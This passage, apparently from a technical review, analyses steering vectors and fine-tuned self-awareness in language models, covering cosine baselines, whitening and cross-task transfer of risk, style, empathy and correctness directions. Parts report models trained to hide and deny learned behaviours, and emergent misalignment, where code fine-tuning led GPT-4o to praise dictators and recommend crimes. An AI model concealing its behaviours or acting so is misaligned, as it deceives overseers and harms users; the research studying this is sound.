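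Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how secure Qwen's code was under the risk vectors, or how it chose between lotteries under the code vectors. We can't infer either from its self-descriptions, because a model may not act as it describes itself. Kocielnik and colleagues blended opposing vectors and shifted models' answers about themselves in one direction and their choices in the other, although stronger blends also weakened the effect on choices.

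The swap therefore tests whether a vector for one trait makes the model claim to have a different trait, and there was little reason to expect this. The best reason would be a general feature for recklessness that covers both gambling and careless programming, and the low rates are evidence against such a feature. They are much weaker evidence about self-awareness, because the trait in the vector no longer matched the trait in the question.

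At least three accounts of what happens inside the model fit the results:

- Fine-tuning gives the model a separate self-awareness feature in each domain. Bozoukov and colleagues favour this account.
- Each vector carries only a trait, such as a liking for risk, and the model already has a general mechanism for describing its traits. The vectors could be perpendicular, and useless in each other's domains, even though one mechanism produces both self-descriptions. This is close to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, in which existing circuits use a concept for several purposes.
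- The model isn't describing itself at all. The risk vector makes answers that favour risk more likely, whoever or whatever the question is about.

*Interim Research Report* contains some evidence that no self-description is involved. When the researchers removed the word "you" from the self-awareness questions, the effect on the answers hardly changed. Steering also affected choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers. A commenter objected that asking whether risk is better than safety isn't very different from asking which one the model prefers, and that the vector shifted self-descriptions less than choices. The researchers agreed that the evidence wasn't conclusive.

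Blandfort and Pawar used a better control: they asked models the same question about AI agents in general. When models saw the exact test items, their predictions about themselves correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.24. Their predictions about agents in general did at least as well, at 0.28. If Qwen under a risk vector also said that AI agents in general love risk, it would be hard to call its answer about itself self-knowledge. But the study also offers some support for localisation, because fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions about that behaviour without broadly improving its predictions about other behaviours.

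### Evidence for a common self-report mechanism

One way to look for a general mechanism is to hold the self-report vector fixed and vary the trait. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Introspection Adapters*, using hundreds of fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a known behaviour. They trained a single adapter that, when added to any copy, makes it describe its own behaviour. They then added the adapter to 56 new models with hidden behaviours, all trained not to confess them. With the adapter, 50 of these models gave at least some correct descriptions.

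In a smaller version of the experiment on Qwen3-14B, a single fixed vector at layer 20 increased the rate of correct reports 2.38-fold. Because the vector is fixed, the information about which behaviour a particular copy has learned must come from the fine-tune, while the vector supplies something that works across many traits. However, a vector that only encouraged the model to guess common quirks would sometimes be right too, and false reports are a problem with this method. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the adapter on eight models and classed 59% of the answers as hallucinated behaviours. The adapter worked on every prompt for a model that inserted French phrases into English answers, but on none for a model that switched to French entirely.

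Their own method combines a part specific to each trait with a general part. For the specific part, they trained an adapter for each model to keep the direction of the learned behaviour active while the model answered questions about itself. When they used a random direction instead, the model produced no reports. The general part is a direction that separates describing a behaviour from performing it, which they extracted once from the original model and reused for every behaviour. This combination could produce Bozoukov and colleagues' results without any separate self-awareness features, because swapping the trait directions would change what the model reports without changing the general part.

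*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how different vectors can activate the same reporting mechanism. The researchers added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to Gemma 3 27B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Different vectors activated different features in the layers soon after the injection. Those features then suppressed a common set of later features that make "no" the default answer. Training one additional vector raised detection by 75 percentage points, even for concepts not included in its training. However, noticing an injected concept is simpler than describing a learned habit, and naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that models use a similar mechanism to report learned tendencies such as risk-seeking, but the swap experiment can't test this.

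Bozoukov and colleagues could have made a cleaner comparison between their "ring" and "spring" adapters, which share a model, a task and a layer, and differ only in the secret word. Any large component that the two vectors had in common couldn't be about the word. Adding that component to a model with a different trait would help show whether it concerns the game or self-description.

### What the swap does establish

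None of these objections affects the results within each domain, where a rank-1 adapter or a single vector was enough to produce self-description. Normalised transfer is highest when the unsteered rate is zero, so whatever the true baseline, the optimised risk vector had at most about a quarter of the code vector's effect on the code questions, and the code vector had at most about a tenth of the risk vector's effect on the risk questions. This is good evidence that the two traits have largely separate features in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

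Testing the stronger claim, that self-awareness itself is local, requires two domains that teach the same trait. Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on either insecure code or wrong answers to trivia questions, and both kinds of training made the models more harmful in general. When asked the same questions about whether they were harmful, the code models rated themselves at 0.36 and the trivia models at 0.62. Training in these unrelated domains shifted how both sets of models described themselves, but the researchers didn't compare the internal directions behind those descriptions.

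## What does a near-zero cosine similarity prove?

A cosine near zero shows that two vectors are almost perpendicular at the layers where someone measured them. To tell whether the model also keeps the two behaviours apart, we need to know how similar the vectors would be if the behaviours were unrelated, and how similar if they were the same. Bozoukov and colleagues give neither figure for their nine cosines between risk and code vectors. A short calculation gives a first estimate of the figure for unrelated behaviours, and other studies give some idea of the figure for identical ones.

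### The cosine between random vectors

Take two vectors of length one, u and w, where u points in a random direction in d dimensions. Rotating the axes doesn't change any angle, so we can turn them until w lies along the first axis. The cosine is then just u₁, the first entry of u. The squares of u's entries add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each squared entry averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so u₁ itself averages zero. Its standard deviation is therefore

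SD(cos) = √(1/d) = 1/√d

The cosine similarity between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.58 in three dimensions, so they are rarely close to perpendicular, but in thousands of dimensions they almost always are. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model in the swap experiment, has a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide, according to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024). At that width the standard deviation is 0.014, so about 95% of random cosines would fall between -0.028 and 0.028.

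The table below gives the nine published cosines in standard deviations from zero, ignoring sign. Rounding in the published figures could change each entry by about 0.4.

| | Code: LoRA B | Code: principal component | Code: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk: LoRA B** | 1.4 | 19.3 | 4.3 |
| **Risk: principal component** | 8.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| **Risk: optimised** | 7.9 | 6.4 | 0.7 |

By this measure, the three pairs made by the same method look random, but the six mixed pairs have cosines too large to be chance. The cosines of 0.19 and -0.27 are about 14 and 19 standard deviations from zero, and a normal distribution puts fewer than one value in 10,000 more than four standard deviations from its mean. Bozoukov and colleagues describe all nine cosines as near zero, which is fair as a description of their size.

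This pattern looks more like a product of how the researchers obtained the vectors than a sign that risk and code share a feature. If they did share one, the pairs made by the same method should show it at least as clearly as the mixed pairs.

The minus sign in -0.27 is arbitrary, because reversing a principal component leaves the variance along it unchanged. Anyone steering with a principal component therefore has to pick the sign that produces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues did this implicitly when they scaled each component by the adapter's average projection onto it, since a negative average reverses the vector.

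### Real activations are not spread evenly

The 1/√d formula assumes that every direction is equally likely. Real activations are anisotropic, meaning that they vary far more along some directions than others and often cluster around a common one. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports an average cosine of 0.75 between two random text activations from the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles both text and images. The average between a text activation and an image activation is 0.65. In GPT-2, *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.997 among 2,000 random embeddings.

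These figures are not the right baseline for steering vectors, which are mostly differences between activations. Subtraction removes whatever the activations have in common. But the differences can still be concentrated in a few directions, and then unrelated vectors overlap more than the formula predicts. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, and they average zero, the cosine between two unrelated ones has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√d_eff, where

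d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When all d directions have equal variance, this effective dimension equals d. When a few directions dominate, it can be much smaller. If it were 100 for the Qwen vectors, the standard deviation would be 0.10, and the cosine of -0.27 would be 2.7 standard deviations out instead of 19. That would be mildly surprising, and unremarkable as the largest of nine.

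One remedy is to measure an empirical baseline by applying the same method to fine-tunes that should have nothing in common and calculating their cosines. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an empirical baseline of 0.11 for a related measure in another Qwen model of the same width, about eight times the theoretical 0.014. The cosines of 0.19 and -0.27 would still stand out against 0.11, but most of the other mixed pairs would not.

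Another remedy is whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction before anyone measures the angle. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses this whitened cosine:

cos_w(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here Σ is the covariance of the model's activations. Whitening removes the clustering. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, it lowered the average cosine between random embeddings to between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven models.

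Whitening can also make perpendicular vectors look related. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, -1) are perpendicular, but dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns them into (0.1, 1) and (0.1, -1), whose cosine is -0.98. So whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the scale, and no scale is right for every purpose. Whitening gives extra weight to directions in which activations vary little, and later layers may or may not respond to those directions.

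Σ is hard to estimate in practice. The covariance in the safety-direction paper comes from 600 activations, which can vary in at most 600 directions. In a model with 5,120-dimensional activations, at least 4,520 directions would have no measured variance. The paper adds 0.001 to the variance of every direction to make Σ invertible, and this constant would then determine the weight given to most of the space.

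The same paper also shows why measuring at only one layer can mislead. The whitened cosine between its two directions starts at 0.47 in the first layer, passes through zero around layer 9 and reaches -0.23 by layer 30, so a researcher who looked only at layer 9 would have found no relationship.

### How much can a small cosine hide?

If two unit vectors each have a component of length c along the same axis and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is c². This is why components of 0.6 gave a cosine of only 0.36 in the three-axis example. Because of the squaring, a modest overlap can produce a cosine near zero. A cosine of 0.04 could come from two vectors that each have a component of 0.2 along a shared axis, which is 14 times the typical component of a random vector.

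Two vectors can also share a component and have a cosine of zero because their other components cancel its contribution. If s and a are perpendicular unit vectors, then (s + a)/√2 and (s − a)/√2 have a cosine of exactly zero, yet each has a component along s equal to 71% of its length. Such cancellation would be quite a coincidence for two vectors from separate training runs, while the squaring effect doesn't depend on chance.

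The importance of a small shared component depends on how strongly the model responds to it. Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors lost 59% of their effect when they became only 5% shorter, so some small components do matter.

The removal test was meant to detect this, but it barely changes a vector when the cosine is low. If a unit vector has cosine c with some direction, removing that direction leaves a vector of length √(1 − c²), by Pythagoras' theorem. The 96% for the largest overlap in the swap experiment is √(1 − 0.27²), and at a cosine of 0.02 the vector keeps more than 99.9% of its length.

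The individual scores don't vary consistently with the overlaps. The pair with a cosine of -0.27 scored 1.00 after removal. Only two pairs scored below 1.00: one scored 0.92 with a cosine of 0.19, and the other scored 0.96 with a cosine of 0.02. In the second of these, the edited vector was practically identical to the original, so the 0.04 shortfall probably reflects noise or the original vector's own rate on Qwen.

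The test shows that the risk vectors didn't work entirely through their overlap with the code vectors. It can't exclude a partial contribution from that overlap, because the scores are at or near their maximum and a weaker vector might also reach 1.00.

### A check on the published vectors

The mismatch between the adapters' B vectors and the principal components affects more than one pair. The first principal component at a rank-1 adapter's own layer should be B or -B because the Qwen2.5 models normalise the input to each block and not its output, an arrangement that the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) calls pre-normalisation. (In Gemma, a normalisation step follows the block, so the check would work only on the output before that step.)

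If the principal components came from the rank-1 adapters at their own layers, the four cosines that involve only B vectors and principal components would have to be equal in absolute value, but they are 0.02, -0.27, -0.12 and 0.00. The risk B and the risk principal component should also have the same absolute cosine with the optimised code vector, but the published values are 0.06 and 0.19. The closest match is for the optimised risk vector, at 0.11 and -0.09, but this difference is still too large to be explained by rounding.

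The mismatch shows that the two code vectors are different, but they could still be similar. The risk B makes an angle of about 89° with the code B and 106° with the code principal component. Allowing for either sign, the two code vectors must be at least 14° apart, so their cosine can't exceed 0.97.

If the principal components came from the higher-rank adapters, the mixed pairs compare vectors from different places. That still wouldn't explain why the mixed pairs overlap more than the others.

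### How similar are two vectors for the same task?

Braun and colleagues' vectors for the same behaviour sometimes had low cosines, but they came from different types of prompt. The low cosines between Wang and colleagues' vectors for a codenamed Python function are more worrying, because the five training runs differed only in their random seeds. The researchers also built an obvious candidate vector by hand, subtracting the model's average activations for the codename from those for the real concept. It also worked well in early layers, yet the learned vectors were no closer to the handmade vector for their own function than to those for other functions. A researcher who relied on cosines would have wrongly concluded that the vectors represented several unrelated functions.

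The training procedure may explain this. Each vector started as a random vector of length one, and the researchers used no weight decay (a penalty that gradually shrinks trained numbers). Any part of the starting vector that didn't affect the model's answers would have received no training signal, so it could have remained in the final vector. If Bozoukov and colleagues started their optimised vectors in a similar way, the cosine of -0.01 between the two domains would be weak evidence, because two vectors both optimised for risk might be no more similar to each other.

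Adapters should be easier to compare because, in standard LoRA, the matrix B starts at zero and so contains only what training has put there. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, measured how much this helps. They fine-tuned seven CLIP models, which match images with text, three times on each of eight image-classification tasks, and compared the complete weight changes.

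| Pair of adapters | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Same model, same task, different runs | 0.424 |
| Same model, different tasks | 0.014 |
| Different models, same task | 0.0002 |

Cosines between random adapters of the same size were typically about 0.0003. Average accuracy barely changed from one run to the next, so two solutions to the same task with a cosine of 0.42 were about equally good. The researchers attribute the similarity to a common starting point. Every run on a given model and task begins with the same gradient, so the runs initially move partly in the same direction. Their proof covers a simplified version of training and shows only that the average cosine is above zero.

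The swap experiment lacks this sort of comparison between adapters for the same task, adapters for different tasks and random adapters. Kawamoto and colleagues studied image models, and weights instead of activations, so the numbers don't carry over to Qwen. But if rank-1 adapters behave similarly, two risk adapters from different runs would have a cosine far above 0.02, and the 0.02 between the two B vectors would be the most informative of the nine figures. A second risk run would be enough to test this.

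Steering vectors in language models can have quite high cosines within a task. In Nguyen and colleagues' study of hints, two methods of building a vector for Gemma-3 12B produced vectors with a cosine of 0.80, and the cosines between vectors for three of the four types of hint were 0.49 to 0.82. The fourth type's vector didn't align with the others, although on average a vector learned from one type of hint worked about as well on another type as that type's own vector. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different question sets were moderately similar even though steering had little effect on most of the sets.

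Sampling noise also limits how high a cosine can be. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* checks for this by building each vector twice, from random halves of the data. Most of these split-half cosines were at least 0.91, but some image vectors for emotion and spatial relations fell as low as 0.45. At 0.45, two vectors built from full datasets would have a cosine of only about 0.6 even if the true directions were identical. Noise on this scale can't turn a high cosine into one near zero, so a good split-half cosine rules out sampling noise as the explanation for a near-zero result.

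### How different directions can have the same effect

Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the activations at strength m. For small m, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

Δo ≈ m J v

where the matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how much each output score responds to each entry of the activations. If n is a vector for which Jn = 0, then v and v + n have the same effect. Most directions don't need to be completely inert for this to matter. Two vectors could each have a fifth of their length along an axis that affects the behaviour and the rest along separate directions that hardly do. Their cosine would be 0.04 and transfer between them would be almost complete.

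In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this argument on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with five traits such as formality and politeness. They built one vector for each trait from the average difference between contrasting prompts, and another from the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from -0.54 to 0.32. In eight of the ten combinations of model and trait, their effects differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a negligible difference.

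The argument is sound, but this evidence for it is not very strong. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared one steered output with another, so two vectors that both do very little would pass the test as easily as two that both work. The most striking pair, with a cosine of -0.54, also involves a principal component, so the sign of the cosine depends on how they oriented that component.

In a stronger example, which Nadaf cites, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all produced the same behaviour. If 800 unit vectors were exactly perpendicular, the squares of their components along any one axis could add up to no more than 1, so a typical component would be at most about 0.035. With components that small, the vectors could not all work mainly through one common axis at the layer where the researchers added them, unless the model were extremely sensitive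 to that axis. It seems more likely that their effects converge in later layers, as in the experiments where different injected concepts suppressed the same later features.

If different directions can have the same effect, cosine similarity should be a poor guide to transfer, as it was in Nadaf's study of function vectors. Nadaf extracted a vector from each of eight prompt templates per task and tested it on the other seven. The task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variation in transfer, depending on the model, and the cosine added at most 1.1 percentage points. The correlation between cosine and transfer ranged from -0.20 to 0.13, so in some models better-aligned vectors transferred slightly worse. A preliminary study found a correlation of -0.57, but it covered only three tasks, and the vectors barely worked in two of them. Transfer correlated most strongly with how well a vector performed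 on its own template, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

High cosines didn't guarantee transfer either. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, Nadaf counted 4,616 cases (apparently treating each layer separately) in which two vectors had a cosine above 0.80 but transfer accuracy was below 40%. This count exaggerates the problem, however, because vectors for synonyms, object colours and first letters reached only about 36% accuracy on their own templates, so they would fall below 40% even if they transferred perfectly. For object colours, average accuracy was slightly higher on the other templates than on the original one.

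All these comparisons are between wordings of the same task, so they don't show whether a cosine of 0.02 between two domains predicts failure. The comparison across topics in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* is more relevant.

### When a shared past makes cosines too high

Researchers sometimes compare fine-tuned models by subtracting the original model's weights from each one's and comparing the differences. These differences can look similar even when the tasks are unrelated, if the models share some of their training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, then search, then online customer service, then instruction following. The total weight changes from the original model after the third and fourth stages had a cosine similarity of 0.98.

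The order of training almost guarantees this high figure, because the model at the end of the last stage contains everything from the earlier stages plus one small addition. If that addition is perpendicular to the earlier change and t times as long, the cosine between the total changes before and after the last stage is 1/√(1 + t²). With t = 0.2, it is 0.98. When the researchers isolated what reinforcement learning added at each stage, no two of these additions had an absolute cosine above 0.004.

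They describe these isolated changes as nearly perpendicular, which is accurate because the cosine is close to zero. But in a model with about eight billion weights, the cosine between two random changes has a standard deviation of roughly 0.00001, so a cosine of 0.004 would be hundreds of standard deviations from zero.

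## Does a direction for one trait carry over to a different task?

The swap between risk and insecure code changed both the trait and the subject matter. A fairer test keeps the trait fixed and changes the task, as studies of risk-taking, writing style, empathy and answer correctness have tried to do.

All of these studies use ordinary chat models that were not fine-tuned for the trait, and get each vector by comparing a model's activations in contrasting situations. If such a vector carries over to another task, the original model probably already has something that serves both tasks, and fine-tuning on one of them could use it. A failure to carry over is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning might create a connection that the original model lacks. The lottery models may be an example, since training on choices alone changed how they described themselves. Kocielnik and colleagues take this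 as a sign that training can strengthen an initially weak link between behaviour and self-description.

### Risk-taking in two games

Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B were tested on two games that psychologists use to measure risk-taking in people. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is told the stakes and how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards, then chooses how many cards to turn over. Each safe card earns points, but a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the model chooses how many times to pump a balloon. Each pump adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point, and the winnings are then lost. The score in both games is the log-odds that the model chooses more than half of the maximum number of cards or pumps.

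The strongest vectors came from the models' own choices. One method ranked versions of a game by how boldly the model acted in each, then subtracted the model's average activations in the cautious half from those in the bold half. A second method fitted a classifier, or probe, to a similar contrast. In all 16 combinations of two methods, two games and four models, the vector changed behaviour in the game it came from by more than the random-vector threshold. The median effect was 42 times the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects.

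The same vectors did almost nothing in the other game, as these changes in log-odds show:

| Method | Game the vector came from | Effect in the card game | Effect in the balloon game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | Cards | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Difference in averages | Balloons | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| Probe | Cards | 1.77 | 0.09 |
| Probe | Balloons | 0.03 | 0.75 |

Across all models and both methods, retention on the other game was 7%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 13%. This may overstate transfer, because Kocielnik and colleagues ignored the sign of each effect when they calculated retention, so random movement in either direction counts as transfer. Also, 7% of 42 standard deviations is about 3, below their threshold of 3.5 for a real effect.

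An insensitive measure can't explain the result, because each game's own vectors changed its score a lot. The vectors also weren't simply making the models choose larger numbers, because the models answer with a number in both games, so such vectors should have worked in both.

A more plausible explanation is that the vectors represent how favourable the board is, rather than a taste for risk. The researchers built them by comparing situations in which the same model was bolder or more cautious, and in the card game those situations presumably differ in how good the odds are. Adding such a vector would make the model turn over more cards without changing its attitude to risk, and we wouldn't expect it to affect the balloon task.

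It is also unclear whether the two games measure one trait. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study of people in which scores on risk questionnaires agreed with one another, while behavioural risk tasks correlated only weakly with one another and with the questionnaires. The 7% is good evidence against a single direction that controls choices in both games. But if the games measure partly different things in people, this test hasn't fully held the trait fixed either.

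### Describing risk and taking it

The study also compared models' behaviour with their self-reports on two questionnaires. The BFI-44 has 44 general statements about personality, none of which mentions risk. The study scored it by how closely the answers matched the typical personality profile of people who take risks. DOSPERT asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races.

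Besides the vectors from choices, they built vectors from instructions for playing each game ("Take maximum risks"), from descriptions of people who take risks, and from personality profiles that don't mention risk. The table shows how many combinations of vector, model and test passed the random-vector threshold in the intended direction.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour in the games | Answers to the questionnaires |
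|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Median effect within the random range |
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers and personality profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

The descriptions changed what the models reported about themselves but not how they played. Even at up to eight times the standard strength, the average effect on behaviour stayed within the random range, and three of the vectors eventually made Qwen more cautious in the card game.

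The description vectors were fairly weak, however. The models responded much more strongly when Kocielnik and colleagues put the original descriptions in the system prompt. Even at its highest strength, a vector for thrill-seeking had only about a fifth of the matching prompt's effect on the questionnaires and less than a tenth of its effect on the games. The prompts changed behaviour somewhat, although much less than they changed self-report. The 0 of 40 result therefore overstates the split between self-report and behaviour, but the split isn't entirely due to the use of vectors.

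The description vectors carried over from one questionnaire to the other. Those built from personality profiles moved answers to the risk questionnaire by a median of 8.8 standard deviations, compared with 8.9 for the general one. Part of this could come from the shared format, since both questionnaires ask for a numerical rating. A vector built from an instruction to choose a large number, with no mention of personality, moved answers to the general questionnaire about as much as some of the trait vectors did. But removing the twelve surface directions from the trait vectors left about two-thirds of the effect, so the format isn't the whole explanation.

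Only the instruction vectors seemed to affect both behaviour and self-report, and their effect on behaviour came largely from wording. The full instruction also told the model to "Flip as many cards as possible". A control vector built from "Always turn over many cards", which doesn't mention risk, changed behaviour in the card game more than the vector from the risk instruction (2.9 against 1.9). After the researchers removed the surface directions, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the choice vectors. The instruction vectors' remaining effect didn't exceed the random-vector threshold at any strength.

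These results seem to conflict with the self-awareness experiments, in which a vector trained only on lottery choices made a model describe itself as risk-seeking. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training could account for the difference. The tasks themselves could also account for it. In the card game, the model only has to give a number of cards, whereas a lottery question puts a risky option next to a safe one. A vector that makes the model favour the risky option in hundreds of different lotteries may well have to represent risk.

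### Separate directions, common processing

The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-report. After the researchers removed the self-report directions from the behaviour vectors, the instruction vectors kept 97% of their effect on behaviour and the choice vectors kept 92%. In the opposite test, the instruction vectors kept 102% of their effect on self-report after the researchers removed the choice directions. As in the swap experiment, this high retention adds little evidence beyond the low cosines between the vectors.

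Removing directions from the activations while the model runs was much more damaging. In these tests, the researchers removed the directions of other vectors that move the same kind of output:

| Vector and effect | Retention after editing the vector | Retention after editing the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, on behaviour | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices, on behaviour | 92% | 40% |
| Descriptions of risk-takers, on self-report | 72% | 38% |
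| Personality profiles, on self-report | 76% | 32% |

The gap between the columns suggests that vectors which start out separate still depend on the same activity in later layers.

However, the shared activity might have nothing to do with risk. The model has to turn some internal state into a rating for every questionnaire answer and produce a quantity for every game answer. Interfering with either step would weaken all the vectors that rely on it. Kocielnik and colleagues raise this possibility because removing the surface directions from the activations also disturbed unsteered answers. These figures also compare behaviour with behaviour and self-report with self-report, so they aren't evidence that acting and self-description use the same mechanism.

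By blending a behaviour vector with a self-report vector, the researchers could usually push a model's choices and its self-description in the same direction or in opposite directions. Whatever the two have in common therefore doesn't force them to change together.

### Writing style and empathy

Style seems likely to carry over to new tasks, since a model can write almost anything formally or with emojis. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested this with 36 style vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. To make each vector, they had the model answer short general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, with and without the style, and took the difference in average activations. They then added the vectors to the activations while the models summarised documents or wrote emails.

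Transfer varied widely between styles. Second-person narration and the use of headers and sub-headers transferred poorly in both models, while the tweet style became much more pronounced than on the original questions. More styles weakened in summaries than in emails, which Subbiah and colleagues attribute to summaries being impersonal.

That comparison is hard to interpret, because the study tested each style on either summaries or emails and never moved a vector from one task to the other. Any difference between the tasks might come from the styles instead. Headers and tweets are easier to compare, because both were tested on summaries of forum posts, yet one weakened and the other strengthened. A short summary of a forum post has little room for headers and may resemble a tweet even without steering, so the task itself may favour some styles over others.

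The scoring changed along with the task. One language model rated style from 0 to 100 on the original questions, and a different one rated it from -2 to 2 on the summaries and emails. The researchers also chose each vector's layer and strength using the original questions. They built no vectors from summaries or emails, so there is no home rate for the new tasks and no way to calculate normalised transfer.

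Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, made a smaller change. They used replies to people seeking support on Reddit to build vectors for three components of empathy: acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation and asking about it. To test transfer, they applied the vector for acknowledging feelings, unchanged, to 200 descriptions of distressing situations from another dataset. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 2. The table gives the change in the average score when they subtracted or added the vector.

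| Model | Subtracted, original posts | Subtracted, new situations | Added, original posts | Added, new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.215 | -0.250 | +0.080 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | -0.255 | -0.290 | +0.100 | +0.295 |
| Mistral-7B | -0.290 | -0.295 | +0.120 | +0.260 |

The direction of the effect was the same in every case. Subtracting the vector worked about equally well on both datasets. Adding it worked two to three times as well on the new situations in Qwen and Mistral, but hardly at all in Llama. Ha and colleagues describe this as limited evidence of transfer, not general control of empathy. The model still had to comfort someone in distress, and the researchers had chosen only negative emotions to match the original posts. The test therefore shows that the vector works beyond one collection of posts, but not that it would make a model more empathetic in a setting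 such as a performance review.

They also found that a model can become more or less empathetic without moving far along these vectors. Telling a model that it was a cynical person lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by up to 0.74, much more than subtracting the vector did. Yet across all the persona prompts, the three empathy vectors together captured only about 3% of the squared size of the change in activations. The share is small partly because a persona prompt changes much besides empathy, so direct steering is a better comparison. In Llama and Mistral, steering moved the score and the activations along the vector together, whereas persona prompts could change the score a lot with much less movement along the vector. As with risk, a direction learned from examples of a behaviour differed from the one that a description of a person produced.

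### Correct answers across question sets

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, asked whether models represent correct answers in the same way for different kinds of question. They took the average difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions as a direction, and scored new answers by how far their activations lay along it. They used the direction only to detect correct answers and didn't add it to the model, so their results don't show what effect adding it would have.

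The paper's conclusions changed between versions. In the first version, which covered five models, Armstrong and colleagues reported that the directions for school science, other academic subjects and TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions) were all nearly perpendicular to one another. The latest version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, covers 12 models and reports that the directions from different tests of knowledge are similar, and that only those from TruthfulQA are nearly perpendicular to the rest.

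The first version already contained weak evidence of this. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the cosine between the science and biology directions was below 0.16 in absolute value, yet the science direction was 20 percentage points more accurate on biology questions than the model's own output probabilities. The biology direction gave no improvement. There were only 10 to 30 examples per academic subject, so noise may have made the biology direction a poor detector and made it look more different from the science direction than it really was.

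The separation from TruthfulQA fits the transfer results better. In three small models from the first version, the science direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points, while TruthfulQA's own direction improved it by 38 to 45. Normalised transfer, the first gain as a share of the second, was therefore between 12% and 34%. A higher baseline would make these shares smaller, and the new title suggests that the models' own answers may contain more of the available knowledge than the first version implied.

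Transfer may be low here because the two directions detect different properties, both loosely called "correctness", rather than because models have two notions of truth. The wrong answers on TruthfulQA tend to be confident statements of popular myths, and Armstrong and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper that the TruthfulQA direction separates well-calibrated answers from overconfident ones.

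Even within factual knowledge, the science direction could fail on a different task. The researchers had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to pick the best. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from the model's default answer, although always picking the best answer would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to format, because the direction came from short, tidy answers and the model wrote longer ones of varying length.

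The directions for factual correctness and acknowledging feelings carried over best, but only to new material that called for much the same kind of response. Self-reported risk-taking carried over between questionnaires, perhaps for the same reason. Transfer was poor from describing risk to taking it, and from judging prepared answers to judging free-form ones. Results for writing style were mixed. Risky choice is the exception to this pattern. Almost nothing carried over between the card and balloon games, even though both involve deciding how much risk to take and answering with a number.

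## Which fine-tuned behaviours share a direction across domains?

The strongest evidence for shared features comes from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with vulnerable code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives the rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues trained a control model on the same vulnerable code, presented as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. So whether a model trained on vulnerable code misbehaves elsewhere depends partly on the apparent intent behind the code.

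According to Li and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues later extracted a direction from each of several misaligned models and found that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. But a direction extracted from an already misaligned model can't show whether the original model had a shared feature or training created one. Nadaf therefore looked for the feature before any harmful fine-tuning.

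### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. For each user question, the model wrote one answer under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran the model over that answer twice, once with a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the writer as carefully cautious. The answer's tokens were identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the writer. At each layer, Nadaf calculated

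δ = h̄(reckless) − h̄(cautious)

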